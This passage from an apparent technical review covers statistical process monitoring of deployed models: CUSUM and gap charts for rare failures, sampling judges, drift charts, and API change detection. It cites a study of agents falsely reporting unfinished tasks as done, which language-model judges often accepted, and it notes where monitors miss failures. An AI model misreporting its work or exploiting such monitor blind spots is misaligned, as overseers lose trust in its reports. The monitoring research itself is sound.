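Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for this kind of search in clinical prediction models, where a stable average can hide a decline in one group of patients. They propose looking for the subgroup, above a minimum size, in which the model's performance has fallen most, but they leave the method as an open problem. Pinterest uses one daily sample for all segments, because its system records how each sampled item's views divide among countries, surfaces and other categories.

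The gain depends on the failures being concentrated in a slice that someone thought to define. If they are spread evenly over the traffic, each of the 100 slices has the same failure share as the whole but a hundredth of the outputs, so each slice's mean moves by only 0.009 standard errors, a tenth of the original shift. This would happen if an odd phrase triggered the failure in any language and on any topic.

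Very small slices also have so few possible counts that the analyst often can't set a limit with the desired false-alarm probability. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of hospitals with seven patients and an adverse event in 1.25 per cent of cases. Such a hospital has no adverse events 92 per cent of the time, and this falls only to 84 per cent when the odds of an event double.

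### Charting the tail

When failures score 10 standard deviations above the mean, the individual scores contain almost as much information as a perfect judge would give, because hardly any normal output scores that high, but averaging the scores loses this information.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study a model in which most scores are normal with mean 0 and a small share have mean μ. As with sparse changes, summing the scores fails to detect a share well below 1/√n (one in 1,000 for a million outputs). But the largest score can reveal it, since a million scores with mean 0 rarely include one above about 5.3. In the limit of large n, charting the maximum does as well as any method for shares below n^(−3/4), about one in 32,000, which includes the company's one in 100,000. Donoho and Jin's theorems cover values of μ up to 5.3, and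 failures at 10 are even easier to detect.

Their model has no failures before the change, but the company normally has one a day, so its daily maximum would exceed the limit on 63 per cent of ordinary days. The maximum also looks much the same with one failure as with ten. The company should therefore count the outputs above a high threshold. If scores are normally distributed, only about 3.4 ordinary outputs a day exceed a threshold of 4.5. The table gives the days needed to reach 3 standard errors.

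| Distance of failures from normal | Mean score | Count of scores above 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4,400 | 1 |
| 3 | 12,300 | 86 |

An upper quantile can detect the change only if it is extreme enough. The 99.9th percentile of a million scores is roughly the thousandth largest. Nine more failures at the top shift that rank by nine places, but chance shifts it by about 32, so detection takes 111 days, the same as for the judge with a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate. The 99.999th percentile is roughly the tenth largest score. On an ordinary day that score is about 4.3 and comes from a normal output, but after the change it will often come from a failure.

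Charting the variance of the scores is a simpler option. Squaring the deviations gives a failure more weight, so the daily variance shifts by 0.64 standard errors and the wait falls to 22 days.

When rare events are critical, Dolin and colleagues suggest the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. The extra weight is too small to reveal failures this rare. Against a known baseline, the test statistic averages 1 when nothing has changed, and ten failures among a million outputs raise it by less than 0.01.

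All of these gains depend on the tail of the normal outputs' scores. If those scores followed an exponential distribution, about 4,000 outputs a day would lie more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and 17 would lie more than 10 above it. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, extend the theory to distributions of this kind. They show that the limit of detection depends on how much more likely a score far out in that tail is under the changed distribution than under the unchanged one. A score's distance from the mean in standard deviations isn't enough to determine this, so the company has to learn from its own records how often harmless outputs get extreme scores, and it has the least data on the most extreme ones.

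### Choosing features on which failures stand out

The time an average takes to reveal failures is proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance between failures and normal outputs on the monitored feature. A feature that doubles this distance cuts the time to a quarter, so the choice of feature matters more than the choice between T-squared and MEWMA.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares two ways of finding false successes, where an agent reports finishing a task it hasn't finished. When each method flagged 10 per cent of runs, a detector based on the structure of the run found 72 per cent of the false successes. The strongest language-model judge found 13 per cent, hardly more than the 10 per cent that random flagging would find. The judges tended to accept an agent's claim that it had finished.

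Half of the detector's flags were correct, which implies that false successes differed from the other runs by about 3 standard deviations on the detector's flag and about 0.1 on the judge's. A chart of the judge's flags would therefore need several hundred times as many runs as a chart of the detector's flags to detect the same rise. This ratio is very uncertain because the judge's recall could have been anywhere from 8 to 17 per cent. The detector also ran more than 3,000 times faster than the judge.

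Operators who run their own models can also use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends keeping these when available. In its tests, they were the only signal that transcript length didn't explain, and they remained useful when about 30 per cent of the supposedly good calibration runs were unlabelled failures. Most of this evidence comes from one model family.

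A feature chosen for one failure may be useless for another. A score for dangerous medical advice might put a wrong dose 10 standard deviations from the mean and a leaked password at zero. Then d is zero for the leak, and the leak won't show up in the mean however many outputs are averaged. The company could add features for more kinds of failure, which would slightly raise the limits on each chart, but it can only build them for failures that someone has already thought of.

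## How many failures occur before a chart built for rare events signals?

Charts built for rare events use the gap between consecutive failures, so they can signal at any failure. A daily count ignores when each failure happened. If a company that normally has one failure a day has six in one morning, a daily chart can't signal until midnight.

### Charting the gaps

The g-chart plots the number of good outputs between successive failures. If the failure rate is p, this number averages about 1/p, which is a million outputs for the company. Snow's *stats.g*, a help page for the statistics language R, gives the standard deviation as √(1 − p)/p, which is also about a million. The lower 3-sigma limit is therefore about minus two million. The number of outputs between failures can't be negative, so the chart would never signal a rise in the failure rate.

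Snow advises setting the limits from probabilities instead. If one output in a million fails, the gap between failures has a 0.1 per cent chance of being shorter than 1,000 outputs. A lower limit of 1,000 outputs therefore gives one false alarm per 1,000 failures on average.

A time-between-events chart does the same with hours or days instead of outputs. *The SQUIRE (Standards for QUality Improvement Reporting Excellence) guidelines*, which advise hospitals on reporting improvement work, include an example from an intensive care unit where staff charted the days between bloodstream infections from catheters. Their baseline was 39 observations over 34 months.

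One short gap between failures is weak evidence that the failure rate has risen. After a tenfold rise, gaps under 1,000 outputs are ten times as common but make up only 1 per cent of gaps, so the chart would take an average of 100 failures to signal. In general, if a single-gap chart gives one false alarm per m failures, it takes about m/R failures to detect a rise by a factor of R.

Charts that combine several gaps signal after far fewer failures. Fang and colleagues compared a range of these charts, each set to give one false alarm per 500 failures. Some plot the total time taken by two or more failures. One of their proposed designs signals only when short totals follow each other closely, and another chart smooths the gaps with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). The last row of the table adds a CUSUM of the gaps from Bourke's *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases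 for a Poisson process* (2021), which defines the false-alarm interval slightly differently. The table gives the average number of failures between the rise and the signal.

| What the chart uses | Fivefold rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A single gap | 100.5 | 250.5 |
| Total time for two failures | 25.5 | 133.4 |
| Total time for four failures | 7.4 | 56.3 |
| Repeated short times for two failures | 5.6 | 37.0 |
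| EWMA of gaps | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| CUSUM of gaps | 6.1 | 17.7 |

The EWMA and CUSUM are close to the best for both rises, though each figure comes from a chart tuned to that particular rise.

### The Bernoulli CUSUM

Reynolds and Stoumbos (1999), in *A CUSUM Chart for Monitoring a Proportion When Inspecting Continuously*, proposed a CUSUM that updates after every output. The analyst chooses the normal failure rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that the chart should detect quickly. Each output then gets a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at p₁ than at p₀:

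- a failure scores ln(p₁/p₀)
- a good output scores ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative.

The chart adds up the scores, restarts from zero whenever the sum would become negative, and signals when the sum reaches a limit h.

For a rise in the failure rate from one in a million to one in 100,000, each failure adds 2.3 to the chart's running total and each good output subtracts 0.000009. About 256,000 good outputs, or six hours of traffic, cancel one failure. Failures therefore accumulate if they arrive an hour or two apart, but not if they arrive a day apart.

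The limit h determines how often false alarms occur. Mousavi and Reynolds explain how to calculate that frequency in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*. The analyst adjusts p₁ slightly so that a whole number of good outputs cancels exactly one unit of the rescaled sum. The sum can then take only a limited set of values, so the analyst can compute the exact average number of outputs until a signal for any h.

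Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that this chart is equivalent to a CUSUM of the gaps, which is easier to run for very rare failures. At each failure, the analyst adds a constant k to the sum and subtracts the time since the previous failure. Bourke provides tables of k and h, and finds that the tables also work for the Bernoulli CUSUM if the normal failure rate is about 0.5 per cent or less.

For a tenfold rise and one false alarm per 1,000 failures, Bourke's k is 0.269 and h is 0.699, both in multiples of the normal average gap. The company's average gap is one day, so k is about 6.5 hours and h about 17 hours. If the sum is at zero just after a failure, three more failures within the next 2.6 hours, or four more within the next nine hours, will cause a signal.

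Mousavi and Reynolds compared the Bernoulli CUSUM with a Shewhart chart that counted failures in groups of 400 outputs. The normal failure rate was one in 1,000, successive outputs were slightly correlated, and both charts gave a false alarm about every 32,500 outputs. When the rate rose to four in 1,000, the Shewhart chart took an average of 1,828 outputs to signal and the CUSUM took 1,291. When it rose to ten in 1,000, the averages were 536 and 365. The Shewhart chart could signal only at the end of a group. When it was allowed to signal as soon as the third failure in a group appeared, its average delay after the larger rise fell from 536 outputs to 383.

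*A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (Sego, Woodall and Reynolds, 2008) compares the Bernoulli CUSUM with the Sets method, which health agencies can use to watch for rare events such as birth defects. The Sets method signals when a chosen number of successive gaps between events are all short. The CUSUM signaled faster in all but a very few of the many cases tested.

A CUSUM saves the company the most time when the rise in the failure rate is small. The company's daily count chart takes about 19 days to detect a doubling, while a CUSUM with slightly fewer false alarms, one per 300 days, takes about nine. For a tenfold rise, the daily chart takes about a day and the CUSUM about 11 hours.

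### The shortest possible delay

According to the survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM in 1954 because he wanted a scheme that was easy to run and performed well, and he was not trying to prove that it was optimal.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, supplied a standard to judge it by. Take the average delay for every possible time of the change and every possible history before it, and keep the worst. Lorden showed that when false alarms have to be very rare, no rule can make this worst-case delay much shorter than

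ln(in-control ARL) / (average evidence per observation after the change),

and that CUSUM comes close to this bound. The evidence is the same log-likelihood score that the Bernoulli CUSUM adds up. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard, however long or short the in-control ARL. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* extends the result to a class of processes in continuous time, which includes failures that arrive at random at a steady rate.

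These proofs assume that the observations are independent and that the analyst knows the distribution before and after the change. An operator who has to guess the size of the rise will do somewhat worse.

For failures, the bound takes a simple form. Suppose the rate rises by a factor of R. Each failure adds ln R to the sum. The good outputs that precede it subtract 1 − 1/R on average, because a higher failure rate leaves fewer of them between failures. The net gain per failure is ln R − 1 + 1/R. If m is the number of failures between false alarms while the rate is normal, the number of failures before a signal is roughly

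ln(m) / (ln R − 1 + 1/R).

The normal failure rate cancels out of the formula. With m = 1,000, the formula gives about 5 failures before the chart signals a tenfold rise and 36 before it signals a doubling, whether failures normally occur once in a thousand outputs or once in a billion.

This first-order approximation is far too high for small rises. The next table compares it with Bourke's exact calculations for m = 1,000.

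| Rise in failure rate | Formula | CUSUM, rise at a random moment | CUSUM, rise just after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 96 | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| 2 times | 36 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 times | 16 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 5 times | 8.5 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

A chart can beat the lower bound because the bound holds only as false alarms become extremely rare. The formula assumes that the sum has to reach ln(1,000), or about 6.9, but the limit in Bourke's chart for a doubling corresponds to only about 5.5. The sum is also often above zero when the rise begins, and a chance lull in failures can't take it below zero afterwards.

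The last two columns differ because a rise in the failure rate usually begins partway through a gap between failures. That gap includes time from before the rise, when failures were rarer, which keeps the sum lower. The chart therefore needs about one more failure to signal after a tenfold rise and about two more after a doubling.

The formula more accurately predicts how much the delay grows when false alarms are made rarer. It implies that doubling m adds 0.5 failures to the delay when the failure rate rises tenfold and 3.6 when the rate doubles. In Bourke's tables, raising m from 1,000 to 2,000 adds 0.5 and 3.4 failures, respectively.

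The analyst must measure m in failures, not outputs, because the sum can reach the limit only when a failure occurs. At the normal failure rate, a billion outputs contain about a thousand failures, and so about a thousand opportunities for a false alarm. Putting a billion into the formula instead of a thousand gives 15 failures before the chart signals a tenfold rise, which is about three times too many.

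An operator is more likely to measure the time between false alarms in days. If the company accepts one false alarm every 1,000 days, m is smaller for rarer failures, so the chart can signal after fewer of them. The table gives Bourke's figures for a rise in the failure rate that starts at a random moment, assuming a million outputs a day.

| Normal rate | Normal failures in 1,000 days | Tenfold rise | Doubling |
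|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 5.5 failures, 13 hours | 23.0 failures, 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 4.0 failures, 4 days | 12.6 failures, 63 days |
| 1 in 40 million | 25 | 3.1 failures, 12 days | 7.5 failures, 150 days |

The wait in days still grows as failures get rarer, because fewer occur each day. But when the failure rate rises tenfold from one in 10 million, the wait is four days, compared with 110,000 days for the averaged score.

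### The Shipman murders

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients, most of them older women, usually by injecting them with diamorphine. Police arrested him in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, and considered whether statistics could have exposed him sooner.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, examined deaths among his patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997. Their method is closely related to CUSUM and adjusts for how likely each patient was to die anyway. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate: what is the best method to monitor surgical performance?*, give the scores for the CUSUM version. If a patient's expected probability of death is p and the chart is looking for odds of death that are R times as high,

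- a death scores ln(R/(1 − p + Rp))
- a survival scores ln(1/(1 − p + Rp)).

With R = 2, the death of a patient with a 1 per cent risk adds 0.68, while the death of a patient with a 50 per cent risk adds 0.29.

Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rates they compared Shipman with. That twelve-year difference is probably far larger than the difference from choosing one good chart over another.

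Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, place the earlier alarm at the end of 1985, just before the 65th murder. The 64 murders before it are many more than the handful of failures in the tables above. Shipman's murders passed as natural deaths, so a chart could detect them only as an excess over the deaths expected for any doctor with elderly patients. The total number of deaths rose by a much smaller factor than the number of murders. A company that charts complaints, most of which have harmless causes, would have the same problem.

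Even the 1985 alarm was only theoretical, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors at the time. Researchers later ran CUSUM charts on 1,009 doctors for 1993 to 1999, and 12 charts signalled, including Shipman's. The other 11 doctors had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

The total number of false alarms grows when each new chart adds failures of its own, as each new doctor's chart adds deaths. If the company ran 1,000 models, each with one failure a day, it would need to raise m a thousandfold on each chart to have no more false alarms in total than with one model. By the formula, this would delay detection by about five more failures for a tenfold rise in the failure rate and by up to 36 more for a doubling. Dividing one model's failures among 1,000 customers' charts doesn't require raising m, because the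 charts share the same failures and the total number of false alarms stays about the same.

### Failures that come in bursts

The calculations so far assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. This is doubtful for a language model, because a user who gets a dangerous answer may ask again, and the prompt that produced it may spread on a forum.

Mousavi and Reynolds measured how dependence between outputs affects a Bernoulli CUSUM designed for independent outputs with a failure rate of one in 1,000. When outputs were independent, the chart gave a false alarm about every 50,800 outputs. They then kept the overall failure rate the same but made an output more likely to fail if the one before it had failed. False alarms came 1.5 times as often when the output right after a failure had a 5 per cent chance of failing too, and 3.3 times as often when that chance was 20 per cent.

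Bourke found a similar effect when the gaps between failures varied more than they would if failures arrived at random. In one case, a chart designed to give one false alarm every 300 failures gave one every 98.

Mousavi and Reynolds propose changing the scores to account for the previous output. In their chart for detecting a rise in the failure rate from one in 1,000 to four in 1,000, with the 20 per cent chance of a repeat, a failure after a good output adds 1.39. A failure after another failure adds only 0.01, because repeats are almost as common at the normal rate as at the higher one. At the same false-alarm rate, the new scores reduced the average delay from 1,940 outputs to 1,531.

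The company's traffic mixes the outputs of many users, so a repeated failure will rarely be the next output. A simpler solution is to group failures by user and prompt and count each group once, although this makes the count a little less sensitive to a real rise that repeatedly affects the same few users.

### Guarantees under weaker assumptions

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed a method that controls false alarms without assuming independent outputs or a fixed failure rate. It uses e-processes, which are scores that start at 1 and never become negative. As long as nothing has changed, an e-process has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the analyst decides to stop.

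For failures, the analyst can multiply the score by p₁/p₀ at each failure and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) at each good output. The Bernoulli CUSUM adds the logarithms of these same factors. The score is an e-process if each output's chance of failing, given everything before it, is at most p₀.

An e-detector starts a new e-process at every output, because the change could begin at any of them, and adds up their values. While the process is in control, the expected total after t outputs is at most t. If the chart signals when the total reaches a billion, the analyst therefore knows, without simulation or tables, that the in-control ARL is at least a billion outputs.

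The guarantee makes the chart slower. After a tenfold rise, the chart takes about 15 failures to reach a billion, compared with 5.5 for a CUSUM with the same nominal false-alarm rate. The company can avoid most of the extra delay by starting a new e-process only after each failure. A threshold of 1,000 then guarantees an average of at least 1,000 failures between false alarms. With this change, the chart signals a tenfold rise after six or seven failures, though a doubling could take up to about 40, compared with 23 for the CUSUM.

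The other drawback is that p₀ has to be an upper bound on the normal failure rate. If that rate is usually one in a million but reaches three in a million on some evenings, p₀ must be three in a million. A rise to ten in a million is then little more than three times p₀, and even a CUSUM needs 11 to 13 failures to detect it. Bursts are still a problem too, because one failure can raise the probability of the next above p₀.

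This version also doesn't help an operator who knows nothing about the normal rate. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) addresses that case with a framework in which the distributions before and after the change are both unknown and belong to the same class.

### When the normal rate is zero

If a failure can never happen while the system works properly, one failure is enough for a signal. In the Bernoulli CUSUM, p₀ is then zero and the score for a failure is infinite. For example, the company could create a fake password that exists only in its internal documents. If the password appears in an answer to a customer, those documents have leaked.

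Few kinds of failure have a normal flag rate of zero, because the judge's mistakes alone usually produce some flags. A long record without failures doesn't prove that the true failure rate is zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is about e^(−pn), which falls to about 5 per cent when pn is 3. This gives the "rule of three", which says that after n outputs with no failures, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

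A company that tests 10,000 outputs before launch and finds no failures can therefore rule out only failure rates above three in 10,000 at that level of confidence. At a million outputs a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the company needs three million outputs without a failure, all checked by a judge that misses no failures. The test prompts also have to resemble what real users ask.

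When failures are normally very rare, it is often simplest to investigate every one. If a company expects one failure every three years, treating each as an alarm gives only one false alarm every three years.

### Judging only some of the outputs

These delays count only the failures that the judge sees. If it checks 1 per cent of the company's outputs, chosen at random, the first failure it sees will be, on average, the 100th to occur. There is a 37 per cent chance that it sees none of the first 100, and it takes about 300 failures to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

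A chart built for rare events needs several failures before it signals. If the company judges 1 per cent of outputs, it normally sees one failure every 100 days. By Bourke's figures, a chart set to give one false alarm per 25 observed failures, or every 2,500 days, detects a tenfold rise in the failure rate after 3.1 observed failures. By then, 31 days have passed and about 310 failures have occurred. When every output was judged, the chart signalled after 5.5 failures, or 13 hours.

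The rule of three applies only to the judged outputs. After 100 days, the company has judged a million of its 100 million outputs. If it has seen no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million, so as many as 300 failures may have gone unseen.

Judging the outputs most likely to be failures, rather than a random sample, can greatly reduce the number of failures that occur before the judge sees one. Suppose a filter that needs little compute selects the 1 per cent of outputs that look most dangerous, and these include half of all failures. The judge then does the same amount of work, but the first failure it sees is, on average, the second to occur. The company would still need to judge some random outputs, because the share of failures the filter catches may change and it may miss a new kind of failure completely.

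## What has been found when deployed models were monitored for change?

Charting rare failures requires a judge that can recognise them. Most published monitoring addresses the easier problem of detecting whether the model, or the world it makes predictions about, has changed. The earlier work deals with predictive models, such as a bank's model of which credit card customers will default. Control charts suit these models because their predictions can eventually be checked, as when the bank learns whether each customer defaulted.

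### Charting the gradient of a credit model

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. Analysts usually look for it by charting the model's error rate, but the relationship can change while the error rate stays the same. Suppose a credit model gives all applicants a 2 per cent risk of default, and half of them own their homes. Later, 3 per cent of renters and 1 per cent of owners default. The model still classes everyone as safe and is wrong about 2 per cent of them, as before, although a refitted model could now assign renters a higher risk than owners.

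Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, chart the score vector instead. For customer t, this is

s_t = ∇ log P(y_t | x_t; θ),

where x_t holds the customer's details, y_t is the outcome and θ holds the model's fitted parameters. The log-likelihood, log P, is high when the model gave the actual outcome a high probability. Its gradient, ∇, has one entry per parameter, showing how much a small increase in that parameter would have raised the log-likelihood.

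Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the parameters at which these gradients average zero over the training data. If the relationship later changes, other parameters would fit better, and the average gradient moves away from zero. In a logistic regression, each entry of the gradient is the prediction error (the outcome minus the predicted probability) multiplied by one of the customer's details. In the example above, the errors for renters and owners cancel in the intercept entry, but the average home-ownership entry falls from 0 to −0.005.

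Zhang and colleagues use the score vector in a MEWMA chart in place of the day's statistics, and update the chart after every customer. They estimate the covariance matrix from the training data and the control limit from a later Phase I period, because using the same data for both can make the limit too low. When a neural network has too many parameters for the covariance matrix to be inverted, they add a small constant to each diagonal entry. Another option is to chart only some of the parameters.

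They tested the method on 196,587 customers of a large financial company, of whom 1.8 per cent defaulted within nine months of opening an account. They trained the model on data from 2003 to 2005, set the control limits using data from 2006, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008, as the subprime mortgage crisis developed. With λ = 0.001, the moving average covered roughly the last 1,000 customers, or about a week of data.

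The score-vector chart was consistently above its limit from about March 2007. An EWMA chart of the error rate was consistently outside its limits only from about January 2008, ten months later. A small neural network gave very similar results. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the score-vector chart did better in every example, often by a wide margin. In one example, the drift didn't change the expected error rate.

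The ten-month lead comes from a single crisis, and nobody knows exactly when the relationship changed. The baseline data may also have contained drift. To find out which parameters had moved, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the score vectors by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which converts average gradients into estimated parameter changes. The converted chart for the intercept was above zero from about June 2006, halfway through the year of data used to set the control limits. A higher intercept means that applicants with the same details have become more likely to default, so the drift had probably begun before Phase II.

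The conversion also separates parameters that are easy to confuse. The model used two scores with a correlation of 0.45, an older risk score from the company and a score from a credit bureau. Their unconverted charts looked much alike. The converted charts showed a clear fall in the appropriate weight for the older score and a smaller, different movement for the bureau score.

A change in the mix of applicants can still cause false alarms. If the relationship hasn't changed, the average gradient stays at zero, but the gradients can become more variable, which raises T². Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend charting the individual parameters alongside the MEWMA chart, because those charts are less sensitive to a change in variability.

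The company with the language model would have trouble copying the method because computing the gradient requires a right answer for each request, and most chatbot requests have no single right answer. The method might work better on a classifier that screens the requests, because people can label a sample of them.

### A limit that allows for errors in the fitted model

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2025) addresses how much data this chart needs. The original method sets the control limit from held-out data, which must contain far more than 1,000 observations for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. One reason is that successive values of the moving average are computed from overlapping data, so at λ = 0.001 a thousand consecutive values contain hardly more information than one.

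Wu and Apley train the model on all the data and set the control limit from the same data, so they have to allow for errors in the fitted parameters. Because of these errors, the gradients for new customers don't average exactly zero even when nothing has changed, and this offset doesn't shrink as more customers arrive.

The offset can be large compared with the noise on the chart. For a well-specified model trained on n customers, the offset's variance is about 1/n of a single gradient's. At λ = 0.001, the moving average's variance is about 1/2,000 of a single gradient's. With only 2,000 training customers, the offset would typically be as large as the noise, and a limit that ignored it would cause many false alarms.

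To estimate the combined variation, Wu and Apley use a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing at random, with replacement, from the existing data. An outer loop draws a new training sample and refits the model, reproducing the errors in the parameters. On average, 37 per cent of customers don't appear in a given sample, so they can stand in for new customers. An inner loop reproduces the variation in future data, and the analyst sets the limit from the resulting MEWMA values.

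Without correction, this procedure substantially underestimates how much the charted value varies. Wu and Apley add a correction similar to the "632" rule, named for the 63.2 per cent of customers who appear in an average bootstrap sample. They report that the corrected procedure controls false alarms much more accurately than the original method, especially for small samples and low false-alarm rates. The model must be refitted for every outer sample, which is practical for a credit model but hardly for a large language model.

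### Embeddings and drift in a small region

In *Statistical Process Monitoring of Artificial Neural Networks*, Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto chart the embeddings that a network computes from its inputs, which can be done without waiting for outcomes. They measure each new embedding's data depth, which is high near the centre of a reference set and low at its edge, and convert it to a rank among the reference points. A very low rank signals that the new input is unlike the reference inputs. The embeddings don't have to be normally distributed, but a chart with a false-alarm rate of 0.27 per cent needs at least 370 reference points, because with fewer points even the lowest rank would occur by chance too often.

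In a network with fixed weights, the embedding depends only on the input. A chart of embeddings can therefore detect new kinds of request, but not a change in the right answers to old ones. A chart of the score vector can detect that change, but computing the score vector requires the outcomes.

Both problems become harder when drift affects only a small region of the inputs and labels are scarce. Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, studied this case for models that predict a number. Their method can request 20 labels at each step. It requests some near earlier points where the prediction error was large, and the rest in parts of the input space that it hasn't sampled recently.

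They then chart either the average of the few largest absolute errors or the logarithm of the errors' variance. If 1 per cent of the input space shifts by three standard deviations of the noise, the mean error across 20 random labels moves by an average of 0.03 standard deviations, or 0.13 standard errors. A label inside the affected region is much more informative, but random sampling yields one only every five steps on average.

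The table gives the average number of steps to a signal for a simulated function with two inputs. Four-fifths of the labels were for points near earlier large errors. The chart used the variance and, when nothing had changed, signaled after 200 steps on average.

| Share of inputs affected | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 41 | 18 |
| 2% | 94 | 26 | 10 |
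| 3% | 76 | 19 | 7 |

Pyeon and colleagues' method cut the average detection delay by 39 per cent compared with random sampling, across four functions with up to eight inputs and with the labels split evenly between the two purposes. They also found that, with random sampling, the score-vector MEWMA often took longer to detect drift than the variance chart. Its delay fell only slightly as the drift grew, because a change in 1 per cent of the inputs hardly alters the parameters that fit best overall. Adaptive sampling halved the MEWMA's delay, and the choice of which outputs to label mattered more than the choice of chart.

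Pyeon and colleagues also applied their method to British electricity prices, which they predicted from the hour of the day and the share of solar power. They took 2020 as the baseline and monitored 2022, when an energy crisis disrupted the market. The adaptive method used prices from only eight of the 48 half-hours each day and signalled around 9 March, at about the same time as a chart using all 48. A chart using eight randomly chosen half-hours missed that change and signalled only in August. The adaptive samples also showed that the drift was concentrated between about four and five in the afternoon.

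The company's problem is still very different. A region covering 1 per cent of inputs contains 1,000 times as many inputs as would fail at a rate of one in 100,000. The method also relies on large errors being close together, whereas a dangerous answer may depend on an odd phrase that similar requests lack.

### Log probabilities of one token

Outsiders who use a language model through an API usually have neither its weights nor the right answers, but they can send it the same prompt repeatedly. Chauvin and colleagues recorded a model's replies to the letter "x", which showed the ordinary variation in log probabilities, and used these records to test whether the model had changed.

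The test compares two sets of replies, perhaps from yesterday and today. For each token, the analyst averages its log probability within each set. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(1) − āᵢ(2)|,

where n is the number of different tokens that appear and āᵢ(1) and āᵢ(2) are the averages for token i. APIs typically return only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. If a token is missing from a reply, the analyst gives it the lowest log probability in that reply.

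To judge whether S is unusually large, the analyst pools the replies and repeatedly splits them at random into two sets. The P-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the observed value. This permutation test doesn't require the log probabilities to follow a normal distribution.

Chauvin and colleagues evaluated the test on 290 altered models. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants had further training on between 1 and 512 conversations, and others had some weights removed or random noise added to them. They compared the test with two existing methods. One compares accuracy on each of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the benchmark MMLU. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares the wording of 50-token answers to 25 prompts.

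| Method | AUC | 95 per cent interval | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the test statistic is higher when the original model is compared with an altered model than when it is compared with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the overall gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the first method costs over 2,000 times less.

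The methods differ more clearly in sensitivity when the changes are small. Taking an AUC of 0.9 as reliable detection, Chauvin and colleagues found that log probabilities could detect the removal of about 0.1 per cent of a model's weights. The algebra questions could detect removal only when it reached about 6 per cent, and Model Equality Testing only when it reached half. Log probabilities could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation and changes the weights far less. After one step of fine-tuning one of the models, the LoRA version was about 3,000 times closer to the original than the ordinary version was.

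A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms in continuous use. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, hourly checks would give about 88 false alarms a year on each endpoint (a model as served by a particular provider). Across the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, that would be more than 16,000 a year.

Their live alarm was therefore much stricter. Each hour, they compared two neighbouring windows of 24 replies. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean. They calculated the mean and standard deviation over a window of 100 values. An S of 1.0 roughly means that the listed tokens' probabilities changed by an average factor of 2.7. The rule resembles a Shewhart chart with a moving baseline and very wide limits. It should find sudden jumps, but it could miss a change that builds up over several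 weeks, because the running mean would rise too.

The rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers. Not every endpoint was monitored throughout, so monitoring totaled 42.8 endpoint-years, which gives a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The rule found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

Nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 apparent changes were real. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The true number could well be higher than 37, because the alarm did not respond to shifts far larger than some that the test detected in the laboratory. CUSUM, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest as a possible improvement, could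 accumulate evidence of smaller shifts.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Many APIs don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, from February 2026, presents a method that needs only the first token of each reply. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost equally likely to start the reply.

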